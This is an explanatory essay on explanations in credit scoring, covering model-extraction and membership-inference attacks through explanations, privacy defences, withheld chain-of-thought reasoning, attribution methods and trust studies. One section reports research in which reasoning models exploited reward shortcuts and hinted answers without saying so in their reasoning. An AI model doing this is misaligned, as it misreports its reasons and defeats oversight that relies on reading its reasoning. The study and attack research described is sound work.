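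Few applicants will receive a gradient, but many could receive a counterfactual explanation, which leaks information about the model in a different way. The lender's letter says that eight years of history would have been enough. A rival needed five queries to find that threshold from yes-or-no answers, but the letter gives it in one. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained copies on queries paired with their counterfactuals. On census records, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, Oksuz and colleagues report that 1,000 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Several varied counterfactuals per query worked better than one. This creates a conflict, because variety also helps an applicant, who may be able to dispute a missed payment but not to wait two years.

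Later work recovers some models exactly. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Khouna and colleagues that rebuilds entire decision trees and random forests (collections of trees that vote) when each counterfactual is the closest possible one. The interpretable models that Cynthia Rudin recommends are therefore among the easiest to copy through their explanations. The attack would reveal nothing new about a tree that a lender had already published, but a lender that sent out letters with precise explanations could keep its tree secret only if nobody collected enough of them.

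The harm a copy does to the developer depends on who has it. A rival that used a copy with 93% agreement to make lending decisions would reach a different decision from the original in 70 of every 1,000 applications, and would still lack the lender's repayment records. Someone trying to game the score needs to know far less, perhaps only how the model scores people with a record like their own.

### Finding out whose records trained the model

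Explanations can also expose the people in the training data. In membership inference, an attacker who already holds someone's record tries to find out whether the developer used it to train the model. If a hospital trained a model only on its patients with diabetes, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. Membership in the lender's training data reveals that a person once borrowed there.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, were the first to study this extensively for explanations. Their attack relies on a side effect of training, which tends to push the model's decision boundary away from the records it learns from. Near a boundary, small changes to the inputs alter the output a lot, so the sensitivities there are large and uneven. Far from it they are small. The attacker asks for an explanation of the record, a list of numbers φ₁ to φₙ with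 mean μ, and computes

V = (φ₁ − μ)² + … + (φₙ − μ)²

If V falls below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. Half the test records were, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

With gradient explanations, the attack beat guessing on shopping histories (600 inputs per person) and Texas hospital stays (6,170 inputs). It was ineffective on images and did no better than chance on diabetes patients (127 inputs) and census records. The attack worked better on models that had memorised more of their training data. The Texas model was right on 98% of the records it had trained on and only 52% of new ones, while the census model scored 85% on both. In further tests on artificial data, the signal was almost absent below about 100 inputs, so the lender's two-input formula would reveal almost nothing about past borrowers.

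Two other explanation methods, LIME and SmoothGrad, query the model at many slightly altered versions of a record and summarise the results. The attack failed against both. Shokri and colleagues count this as a possible flaw in the methods, because the altered records may be unlike any real ones and the model's behaviour there may have little to do with the decision being explained. (The small experiment on LIME is weak evidence anyway, since the gradient attack also failed on the shopping data in that set-up.)

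These results do not show that explanations add to the risk when a service already reveals its confidence values. When Shokri and colleagues tested combined attacks, using explanations and predictions together worked no better than using the stronger of the two. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems*, a 2026 dissertation, nevertheless credits them with finding that explanations alongside predictions make membership inference more successful than predictions alone. The explanation matters most when a service returns only a decision and a reason, as a lender does in a letter.

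Explanations that show actual training records leak much more. One method answers "why?" by listing the records that most influenced the decision, and a record often turns out to be among the strongest influences on its own result. An attacker who submits a record and gets it back knows for certain that it was in the data. A lender that explained refusals this way would be handing past borrowers' files to strangers. (Other people's data is also an issue in the Dun and Bradstreet case, an Austrian dispute over credit scoring.) The share of training records exposed in this way varied greatly between groups:

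| Group | Share of dataset | Exposed when one record is shown | Exposed when five are shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diabetes patients | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| Diabetes patients under 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |
| Hispanic diabetes patients | 2% | 40% | 61% |
| All people in the census data | 100% | 10% | 21% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% | 40% |
| Black people | 10% | 9% | 16% |
| People under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% |

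Shokri and colleagues conclude that minorities face the greater risk, because a model has few similar records to learn from and so relies more on an unusual person's own record. They call the finding preliminary, and some groups in the table are very small. Each model trained on 2,000 records, of which only about four came from patients under 10. In the census data, Black people and young people were at lower risk than average, which Shokri and colleagues attribute to their incomes being easier to predict. The risk seems to depend more on how unusual a person is to the model than on whether they belong to a small group.

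### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks are stronger, but it is often hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the explanations. Oksuz and colleagues argue that the figure to report is

success with answers and explanations − success with answers alone

with the attacker's method, knowledge and number of queries held fixed. Many studies change several of these at once. In one attack on an image model by Liu and colleagues, the attacker caught between 22 and 37 of every 1,000 training images while wrongly accusing one in 1,000 of the others. A version that used no explanations also beat older attacks by a wide margin.

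The result closest to the lender's case comes from Pawelczyk and colleagues, who measured the distance between an applicant and the counterfactual. On applications for home-equity credit, according to the review, their best attack identified 5.13% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. On census and diabetes data, several versions performed close to chance. Even at the rates for the credit data, most flags would be wrong if few of the people checked were in the training data. Suppose an attacker holds records on a million people, including the 10,000 borrowers whose data trained the lender's model. The attack would flag 513 of those borrowers and 9,900 other people, so only about one flagged person in 20 would be in the training data. The attack would be more dangerous to someone the attacker already had reason to suspect was in the training data.

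*DeepLeak* (Benhmida and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image models and, according to Oksuz and colleagues, found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier attacks of this kind had. An explanation's sensitivity and sparsity predicted leakage better than which method produced it. A regulator would therefore be mistaken to approve one explanation method as private and ban another.

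Simple models can put the people in their training data at greater risk than black boxes do. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another review, reports that Naretto and colleagues' membership inference attacks were more successful against decision trees, and against simple models built to imitate a black box, than against the black boxes themselves. If a tree keeps splitting until one branch describes a single past borrower, publishing the tree exposes that borrower permanently.

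### What a leaked explanation says about its subject

Explanations can also expose the applicant's own data, even if the model never trained on it. The explanation attributed 80 points to the applicant's shorter history and 60 to the missed payment, compared with an applicant who had ten years of history and a clean record. Anyone who knows the formula can work out from those two numbers alone that the applicant has 10 − 80/20 = 6 years of history and one missed payment.

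Luo and colleagues did something similar with attributions from services by Google, Microsoft and IBM. As Oksuz and colleagues describe it, the attacker first uses their own queries to learn how inputs relate to attributions, then obtains a stranger's report and estimates what the stranger entered. Toma and Kikuchi showed that the reconstruction can be perfect for a linear model with exact attributions. Explanations can indicate a person's race or sex even when the developer has removed that input, because other inputs correlate with it.

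This is a reason for the lender to store explanations as carefully as the application itself, but not to withhold an explanation from the person it is about, who already knows the data.

### Noise, and what it costs

The best-founded protection for training data is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for any possible outcome

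Pr(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome without it)

and the same with the two swapped. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. An attacker who starts out thinking membership is a coin toss can never become more than 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, or 73% sure if ε is 1. At an ε of 8 the limit is above 99.9%, which is hardly a promise at all, so a company's claim to use differential privacy means little without the number.

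Even a detailed explanation has the same guarantee if it is calculated only from a model trained this way. But the noise makes explanations less useful. Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found it substantially reduced both the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations at practical settings. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that noise can move the decision boundary and make advice harder to act on. If noise changed the eight years in the lender's letters to nine, the applicant would wait a year too long, and if it changed them to seven, they would reapply too early and be refused.

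Developers can also alter the explanation instead of the model. Benhmida and colleagues cut leakage by between 46.5% and 95% by trimming extreme values, hiding some of them and adding noise, while reducing usefulness by an average of at most 3.3%. This result covers only membership inference on images. In another study, a simple alteration of the explanations, meant to prevent copying, changed the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Adding fresh noise to every reply is also weak against an attacker who can ask the same question 100 times, because averaging the replies cuts the noise to a tenth.

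Differential privacy for training data does not protect trade secrets, since a rival can copy a model trained with it like any other. It also does not protect an applicant whose letter reaches the wrong person.

### Reasoning text that AI companies withhold

Companies that sell large language models now face the conflict between explanation and copying on a large scale. Their models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers could read this reasoning as an explanation, though it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Rivals could also use it for distillation, which means training a weaker model on examples of a stronger one working through problems.

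OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that users of its o1 models would see a summary of the reasoning instead of the raw text. The company said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of manipulation. It argued that monitoring works only if the model can reason without being trained to please readers, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. It acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping others from training on the reasoning, and objected to the policy.

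A later guide, OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the only reason for showing summaries. According to OpenAI's current documentation, which recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most work, customers pay for the reasoning but do not receive its text. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, do expose their raw reasoning, but *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models will not "for the time being".

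Anthropic has restricted access to its models' reasoning more over time. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for customers who use Anthropic's models through Amazon, says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while customers who wanted the full text from Claude 4 models had to ask their account team. Anthropic's *Thinking* says that no setting now returns the raw text. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no readable reasoning unless the customer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. Customers pay for the full reasoning whether or not they ask for a summary.

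Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent copying through distillation, which often involves "thousands of fake accounts", according to its *Preserved thinking*. It warns that the resulting systems can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against misuse. Anthropic recently tightened the rules on how customers handle the encrypted text, for accounts opened since 31 August 2026 and for every account on its newest models, so some legitimate developers will have to change their software. It also cites privacy, since reasoning can contain private information that sharing a transcript would expose.

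In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Willison (2026) reports that Google, too, returns its models' reasoning in encrypted form, and describes a paper in which researchers still recovered hidden reasoning.

Commercial and safety motives support the same policy here, so an outsider cannot tell how much each contributes. Copying is a more credible threat than in the lender's case, because the reasoning text is useful training material and anyone with an account can request it in bulk. But a bank that used such a model to assess loan applications could give only another model's summary as its reasons, and could not compare that summary with the original reasoning text.

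### Query limits and real services

Most attack experiments assume that the attacker can choose any input and get an explanation each time, without limit. Milli and colleagues studied a hypothetical service, and Shokri and colleagues described their own work as a proof of concept that still faced practical hurdles. A lender that explains only real decisions gives an attacker much less freedom. Each query is a loan application in somebody's name, and the applicant cannot freely invent the record, so the 1,000 queries used to make the census copy would mean 1,000 applications. Applicants could still pool their letters, much as German volunteers pooled data to reconstruct SCHUFA's formula, and they would need only a few letters to reconstruct a short formula.

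Limits are less reliable for a service that is open to everyone. An attack that needs few queries can look like ordinary use, and an attacker can spread a larger one over many identities. Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts suggests that attackers do this outside the laboratory. Limits also do not protect explanations stolen from storage, or a simplified model that the developer has already published.

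A failed attack does not prove that an explanation is safe, because a better attack may follow, as happened between 2019 and 2026. The evidence supports different policies for different ways of delivering explanations. A lender worried about copying or privacy has little reason to refuse each rejected applicant one letter with a specific counterfactual, unless its model is so simple that a few letters would reveal it. In that case, publishing the model might serve everyone better. The lender has much more reason to be careful about a public web page that returns exact counterfactuals for any invented applicant, thousands of times a day.

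## Tests of explanation methods: whether they describe the model correctly

A lender with a 250-input model can answer many demands for openness with post-hoc explanations, without showing anyone the model. Critics, including legal scholars who studied the draft of the EU's AI Act, argue that this entrenches secrecy. Disclosure lets outsiders inspect the model themselves, whereas the provider of an explanation chooses what goes into it and often has an interest in how it reads. If regulators accept explanations as transparency, providers have little reason to open their models, and journalists and researchers then have nothing to examine for faults on behalf of people who cannot read code.

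Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, the lender could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in. An explanation program can also predict the model's decisions well but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose the lender's model doesn't use an applicant's district, but people in one district tend to have short account histories. The program might predict most refusals from district and wrongly report that applicants' addresses counted against them. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models.

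Defenders reply that people can use reasons without seeing the model. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 partly for this purpose. They suggest, in a passage that *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) quotes, that counterfactuals could help people contest decisions by revealing the "external factors and key variables" behind them. Rudin's point about approximation is also weaker here, because the lender can run its model on the applicant's altered details before sending the letter. If the model accepts, what the letter says about those details is exactly true.

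If interpretable models were just as accurate, the lender could switch to one without making worse decisions, and the two sides would have much less to argue about.

### Whether interpretable models lose accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of borrowers with a column for missed payments. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped the team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use.

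Larger comparisons mostly support this for tables. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets by AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An interpretable method called the explainable boosting machine had the highest average, 0.9188. Like the lender's formula, it adds up a contribution from each input, but a contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. Two popular black boxes, LightGBM and XGBoost, averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168. The explainable boosting machine's lead depends on 16 synthetic datasets. The averages imply that LightGBM was about 0.001 ahead on the other 24, though few lenders would notice a gap of either size.

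Some interpretable models do far worse than black-box models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones. On one dataset, logistic regression, which is interpretable, scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a black-box model, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974. A decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.932 on that second dataset, so a developer who tried only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated how much performance is lost by choosing an interpretable model.

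It is hard to know in advance which simple model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Some methods were consistently better than others at predicting a number. For sorting cases into two classes, such as accepting or refusing a loan, there was no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would perform best.

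Additive models lose accuracy when the effect of one input depends on several others, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). For example, a missed payment might indicate risk only in applicants who also have high debts and a new job, and an additive model cannot represent that combination. The same paper says that deep neural networks generally do best where data is plentiful, though tree-based black boxes usually outperform them on tabular data. Images are even harder for simple models, because a single pixel means little by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, but argues that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy.

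There is less evidence from outside computing benchmarks. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which black-box models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but only to a limited extent. It also describes a study of public-policy tasks that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

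In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) trained four models on a well-known set of 1,000 German loan applicants and tested them on 200. Logistic regression was right 74% of the time, a random forest 75%, a neural network 70% and boosted trees 69%. The random forest classified about two more applicants correctly than logistic regression did.

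A lender with an ordinary table of financial records probably loses little accuracy by using an interpretable model, provided it tries several. It is less certain how easily a person could follow that model. An additive model with 250 curves can be inspected, but according to Rudin, a person can keep at most nine things in mind at once. Aiming for compactness slightly reduced performance in the 40-dataset comparison, where the two methods it introduced for this purpose trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points.

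The accuracy figures weaken one argument for black boxes but do not affect the argument from trade secrecy, so lenders may still have reasons to keep a black box. Rudin points out that companies that charge for individual predictions could lose their profits if customers could use a simple public rule instead, and sees no remedy except policy. Interpretable models are also among the easiest to copy, as the attacks on decision trees showed.

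### What a feature attribution measures

Many organisations will keep their black boxes, and feature attribution is a common way to explain them. The lender's short formula shows what an attribution means, since anyone can check the answer. The refused applicant has six years of history, one missed payment and a score of 560. The average applicant, let us suppose, has four years, no missed payments and a score of 580. Compared with the average, the applicant gains 40 points for history and loses 60 for the missed payment:

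580 + 40 − 60 = 560

A typical accepted applicant has eight years, no missed payments and a score of 660. Against that baseline, the same six years count for −40:

660 − 40 − 60 = 560

An earlier example showed that the share of the blame can change with the baseline. Here the sign changes too, so a lender could truthfully tell the applicant either that their account history helped them or that it hurt them. An applicant told only that it helped would not learn that two more years of history would have been enough for a loan. Any attribution sent to an applicant should therefore name its baseline, and the typical accepted applicant is usually the better choice for someone who wants to know why they were refused.

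Models whose inputs interact add another difficulty. The most widely used attribution method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It reveals the applicant's inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order. With the lender's formula the order makes no difference. But suppose the lender deducted 60 points for a missed payment from applicants with at least five years of history, and 100 from everyone else. Starting from the average applicant, the two orders give:

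- history first: 580 → 620 → 560, or +40 for history and −60 for the missed payment
- missed payment first: 580 → 480 → 560, or −100 for the missed payment and +80 for history.

SHAP reports the averages, +60 for history and −80 for the missed payment. These add up correctly, but the +60 doesn't predict how a two-year change in history would affect this applicant. Gaining two years would raise the score by 40 points, and losing two would lower it by 80.

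SHAP also needs a rule for scoring an applicant when it has revealed only some of their inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each rule produces a different set of values, and reviews work that found critical flaws in the most common one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared eight definitions under identical computing conditions and found systematic differences between them, such as in how many inputs received a nonzero value. Knowing that a lender "uses SHAP" is therefore not enough to know how it calculates its explanations.

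### Disagreement between methods

Other methods, such as gradients, answer other questions. Multiplying an input's gradient by its value gives something closer to the total points that the input contributed. For the refused applicant and the original formula, four correct calculations produce this:

| Calculation | History | Missed payment | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +20 | −60 | Missed payment |
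| Gradient × input | +120 | −60 | History |
| SHAP, average applicant as baseline | +40 | −60 | Missed payment |
| SHAP, typical accepted applicant as baseline | −40 | −60 | Missed payment |

Krishna and colleagues studied how often such differences arise in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used more than one explanation method and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

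The researchers measured these concerns with metrics such as feature agreement, the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common. Two top-five lists with three inputs in common score 0.6. Rank agreement also requires the shared inputs to be in the same position. The researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. With a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loan data, which has 20 inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where for most pairs fewer than one in ten of the top words held the same rank. It also tended to be at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

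For images, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or individual pixels. LIME, which summarises the model's behaviour near one case, agreed with SHAP about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 people, mostly users of explanation methods, what they did when the methods disagreed. Of the 14 who said they had met this problem in their own work, half used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and about a third did not know what to do. Together these groups make up the study's headline figure of 86%. The sample is too small to support a precise percentage, but the participants clearly had no agreed procedure.

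Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that any of them misdescribed the model, as the table shows. But it gives some support to the critics of explanation, because a lender can choose whichever defensible account suits it. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations misleading to an auditor. Even an honest lender would struggle to choose a method. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods in a controlled benchmark and found that none was best throughout. It warns that choosing a method by reputation could produce plausible but inaccurate explanations of adverse decisions.

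Some instability is unavoidable. Suppose the lender's records include both years of account history and the age of the oldest account, which are nearly the same. One model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second, depending on chance in training. A faithful ranking must then put a different input first for each model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when inputs correlate in this way, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete. A lender that retrained its model every month could send the same applicant a different main reason each time, even though every letter was accurate. It could avoid this by reporting the two inputs as a tie, or as one item called "length of credit history".

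### What an attribution does not tell the applicant

Applicants are likely to read an attribution as advice. If a letter attributes +40 points to the size of the requested loan, they may conclude that asking for more would help. Suppose the model adds 10 points for every $1,000 requested up to $10,000, then subtracts 10 for every further $1,000. A $12,000 request earns 80 points. If the average applicant earns 40 points for loan size, the attribution is +40, but asking for $13,000 would lower the score. Now suppose another model adds 10 points for every $1,000, however large the request. The same request earns 120 points. If the average applicant earns 80, the attribution is again +40, but here a larger request would raise the score.

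Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their result covers every attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP has. One is that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the baseline. The other is that if a model simply adds up separate contributions, the attribution for each input depends only on that input's own contribution. Imagine a test that looks at the attribution and decides whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction. Let p be its chance of being right about a model in which the prediction rises, and q its chance for one in which it falls, each measured on the model that fools the test most often. Then

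p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves one half plus one half, so the attribution is no better than guessing. The theorem applies to any family of models flexible enough to bend as the loan-size example does, including ordinary neural networks. It does not apply to linear models like the lender's formula, for which all the usual methods correctly identify each input's effect.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five made up of tables (one about credit approval) and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and a related method, integrated gradients, were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad did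 much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

They recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again. For the applicant's question about the loan, two extra runs would show whether asking for $11,000 or $13,000 was better. Broader questions take more runs. Checking whether a model responds to any of ten inputs could take about 20,000, even under helpful assumptions about how smooth the model is. The lender can run these tests itself without opening the model to outside queries.

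Counterfactuals are similarly limited, because the software that searches for them usually cannot guarantee that it has found the nearest one. The lender's letter therefore shows only that one particular altered applicant would succeed. The refused applicant will naturally assume that nine years of history would be at least as good as eight, which is true for the short formula but might not be for an arbitrary black box.

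Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) define this idea precisely in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the models that a recipient considers possible and that fit the decision, then remove those that do not fit the explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions on other cases. A SHAP explanation is uninformative in this sense if the model could be a decision tree of any size, but it becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree has only a few levels. They prove similar results for gradients and counterfactuals, which become informative if the recipient knows a limit on how sharply predictions can change.

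These proofs support Rudin's view that explanations work best for models that hardly need them. They also suggest that a lender could keep its black box and still guarantee, and let a regulator verify, that more years of history never lower a score. The applicant could then rely on the letter's eight years as a minimum, provided nothing else in the record or the model changed.

### Grounds for contesting a decision

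An applicant who thinks a refusal was a mistake needs different information from one who wants to do better next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that standard explanations mainly help the second applicant. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the model would accept someone almost identical to the refused applicant. If the two deserve the same treatment, the model has misjudged one of them, but that may be the person it would accept. Attributions have the same weakness. If LIME indicates that a higher income lowers the score, the model is probably wrong about someone with a similar record, but not necessarily about this applicant.

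Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards. The simplest is a factual error. If the missed payment belongs to someone with the same name, the corrected score is 620 and the lender should make the loan. To find such errors, people need to see the data held about them and try corrected values in the model. Another kind is evidence the model did not use, such as a bank's admission that its computer failure caused the missed payment.

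The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. A developer makes many arbitrary choices in training, including the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the lender trains 100 models in the same way, with similar accuracy, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 accept. Whichever decision the data justify, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure to applicants.

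The figure would be valuable, because an applicant whom all 100 models refused is in a very different position from one whom 51 refused. A close split seems a better reason for human review than for automatic reversal, since the refusal may still be right. Only refused applicants will contest close decisions, so a lender that reversed every close refusal would also take more risk than it had chosen to.

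Freiesleben and colleagues may slightly undervalue the ordinary letter. A counterfactual shows the applicant that the missed payment, one of perhaps 250 entries, is worth checking, even though it cannot prove that the entry is an error.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), the legal scholar Łukasz Górski questions whether an account of the model is what applicants need. He warns of a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender formally complies with a duty to explain but the customer learns nothing useful. In a typical technical explanation, a bank might tell a customer that being 55 contributed 40% to the refusal, or that it would have accepted the same person at 50. The customer cannot become younger, and neither statement shows whether the bank was entitled to count age in that way. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone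 reached a conclusion and what supports it. On this view, a right to explanation should include a legal justification for the decision as well as a technical account.

A justification for the refused applicant would have to give the reason for the 60 points, which neither the letter nor the published formula provides. The lender might show that borrowers with a missed payment default more often, that the record is accurate, and that the law allows its use. Górski notes that the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their finances.

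However, justification cannot replace a correct description of the model. A lender could write a persuasive defence of counting missed payments even though its model had refused the applicant because of their district. Górski's broad reading requires both, but someone would still have to check that the reasons in the defence determined the result.

### Whether language models state their real reasons

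The reasons a language model gives for its answer can also misdescribe how it reached that answer, and this is easy to overlook when the reasons are fluently written. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what changed its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. In another experiment, they trained models on tasks with an illegitimate shortcut to a high score. The models learned to use the shortcut almost every time, but on most of the tasks their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

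Both models are now old, and exam questions are not loan applications, so these rates do not apply to a bank's system today, but a bank could use the same method. If a loan officer's casual note changed a model's decisions on 100 applications, and the model behaved as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, about 75 of its explanations would not mention the note. The bank could discover this by running each application with and without the note, but applicants could not, because they would see only the stated reasons.

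## Experiments and surveys: what people do with explanations and disclosures

Loan applicants who are refused and see only the lender's stated reasons must decide whether to believe them and whether to accept the decision. Organisations often argue that openness builds trust, and experiments mostly support this when openness means giving an explanation, but the trust is not always deserved. In several experiments, people who saw more of how a system worked were no better at noticing its mistakes, and in some they were worse.

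### Access to the algorithm and reasons for the decision

A government office can let outsiders see its algorithm, explain its decisions, or do both. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested how each affects trust, using two invented scenarios. One was a visa denial, where officials have little discretion, and the other was a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have much more.

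Grimmelikhuijsen found that explanation affected trust more than access did, and concludes that access alone is not enough to foster trust. The effect partly extended to the human decision-maker, so an office that explains its algorithm may also increase trust in its staff. But the effects were inconsistent across the two scenarios, a visa refusal and a fraud investigation, so generalising from one to the other is risky.

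The weaker effect of access is unsurprising, because few survey respondents would read an algorithm even if they could. A survey experiment can measure how much the offer of access reassures people, but not what journalists or researchers would find if they examined the algorithm.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the study in China. Explanation raised trust again, but this time access mattered too, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion. The difference might reflect Chinese attitudes to government or ordinary variation between samples. One replication can't settle which. Results from two very different countries now support the finding about explanation, but the finding that access matters less is more doubtful.

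Other Dutch experiments raise doubt about what causes the added trust. For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues built a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give the public recommendations. In a representative sample of 717 people, some read an explanation of the procedure, some the rationale for the recommendation, and some both. Every version raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested instructions on how to get the result they wanted, much like the lender's advice to wait until the applicant has eight years of history.

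Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues conclude that any form of explanation strengthens trust. They suggest people may respond to the effort a government makes to explain, "regardless of the nature of this explanation". If so, a vague explanation would build about as much trust as an informative one, and an organisation that cared only about trust would have no reason to spend money on the informative one.

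### Information for people with a disappointing result

Most of these experiments use imagined decisions, but Kizilcec's *How Much Information* (2016) studied real grades that mattered to the students. The 103 participants were taking an online course in which classmates marked each other's essays, and software then adjusted the marks for harsh or lenient markers. One group saw only the final grade. Another also read a short account of the adjustment, and a third saw the account, the original marks and how the software had changed them. All of them then rated the system on fairness, accuracy, understanding and trust in their classmates, and Kizilcec combined the ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

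Kizilcec counted students as disappointed if they had given their own essay over two points more than the final grade.

| What students saw | Average trust, disappointed students | Average trust, other students |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and account of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, account and original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The short account closed the gap between disappointed students and the rest, and the original marks reopened it. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency. The averages are rough because each group had only 30 to 39 students, and fewer once split by disappointment.

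The advice also treats trust as the goal. In the short account, students read that the software corrected for bias using "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few of them could have checked. A student would need the original marks to dispute a grade. Someone who discovers that three classmates gave a high mark and the software lowered it has a reason to trust the system less, and may be right. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures might have confused students, since those who saw them rated their own understanding lower than those who read only the account. If confusion reduced their trust, a clearer presentation might restore some of it without hiding the marks.

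### Admitting that AI played a part

Telling people that AI was involved, without explaining it, tends to lower trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, compared people who disclosed their AI use with people who did not. Their summary, *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, covers 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

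Schilke and Reimann found that neither changing the wording of the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to people seeing the use of AI as less legitimate, or less proper.

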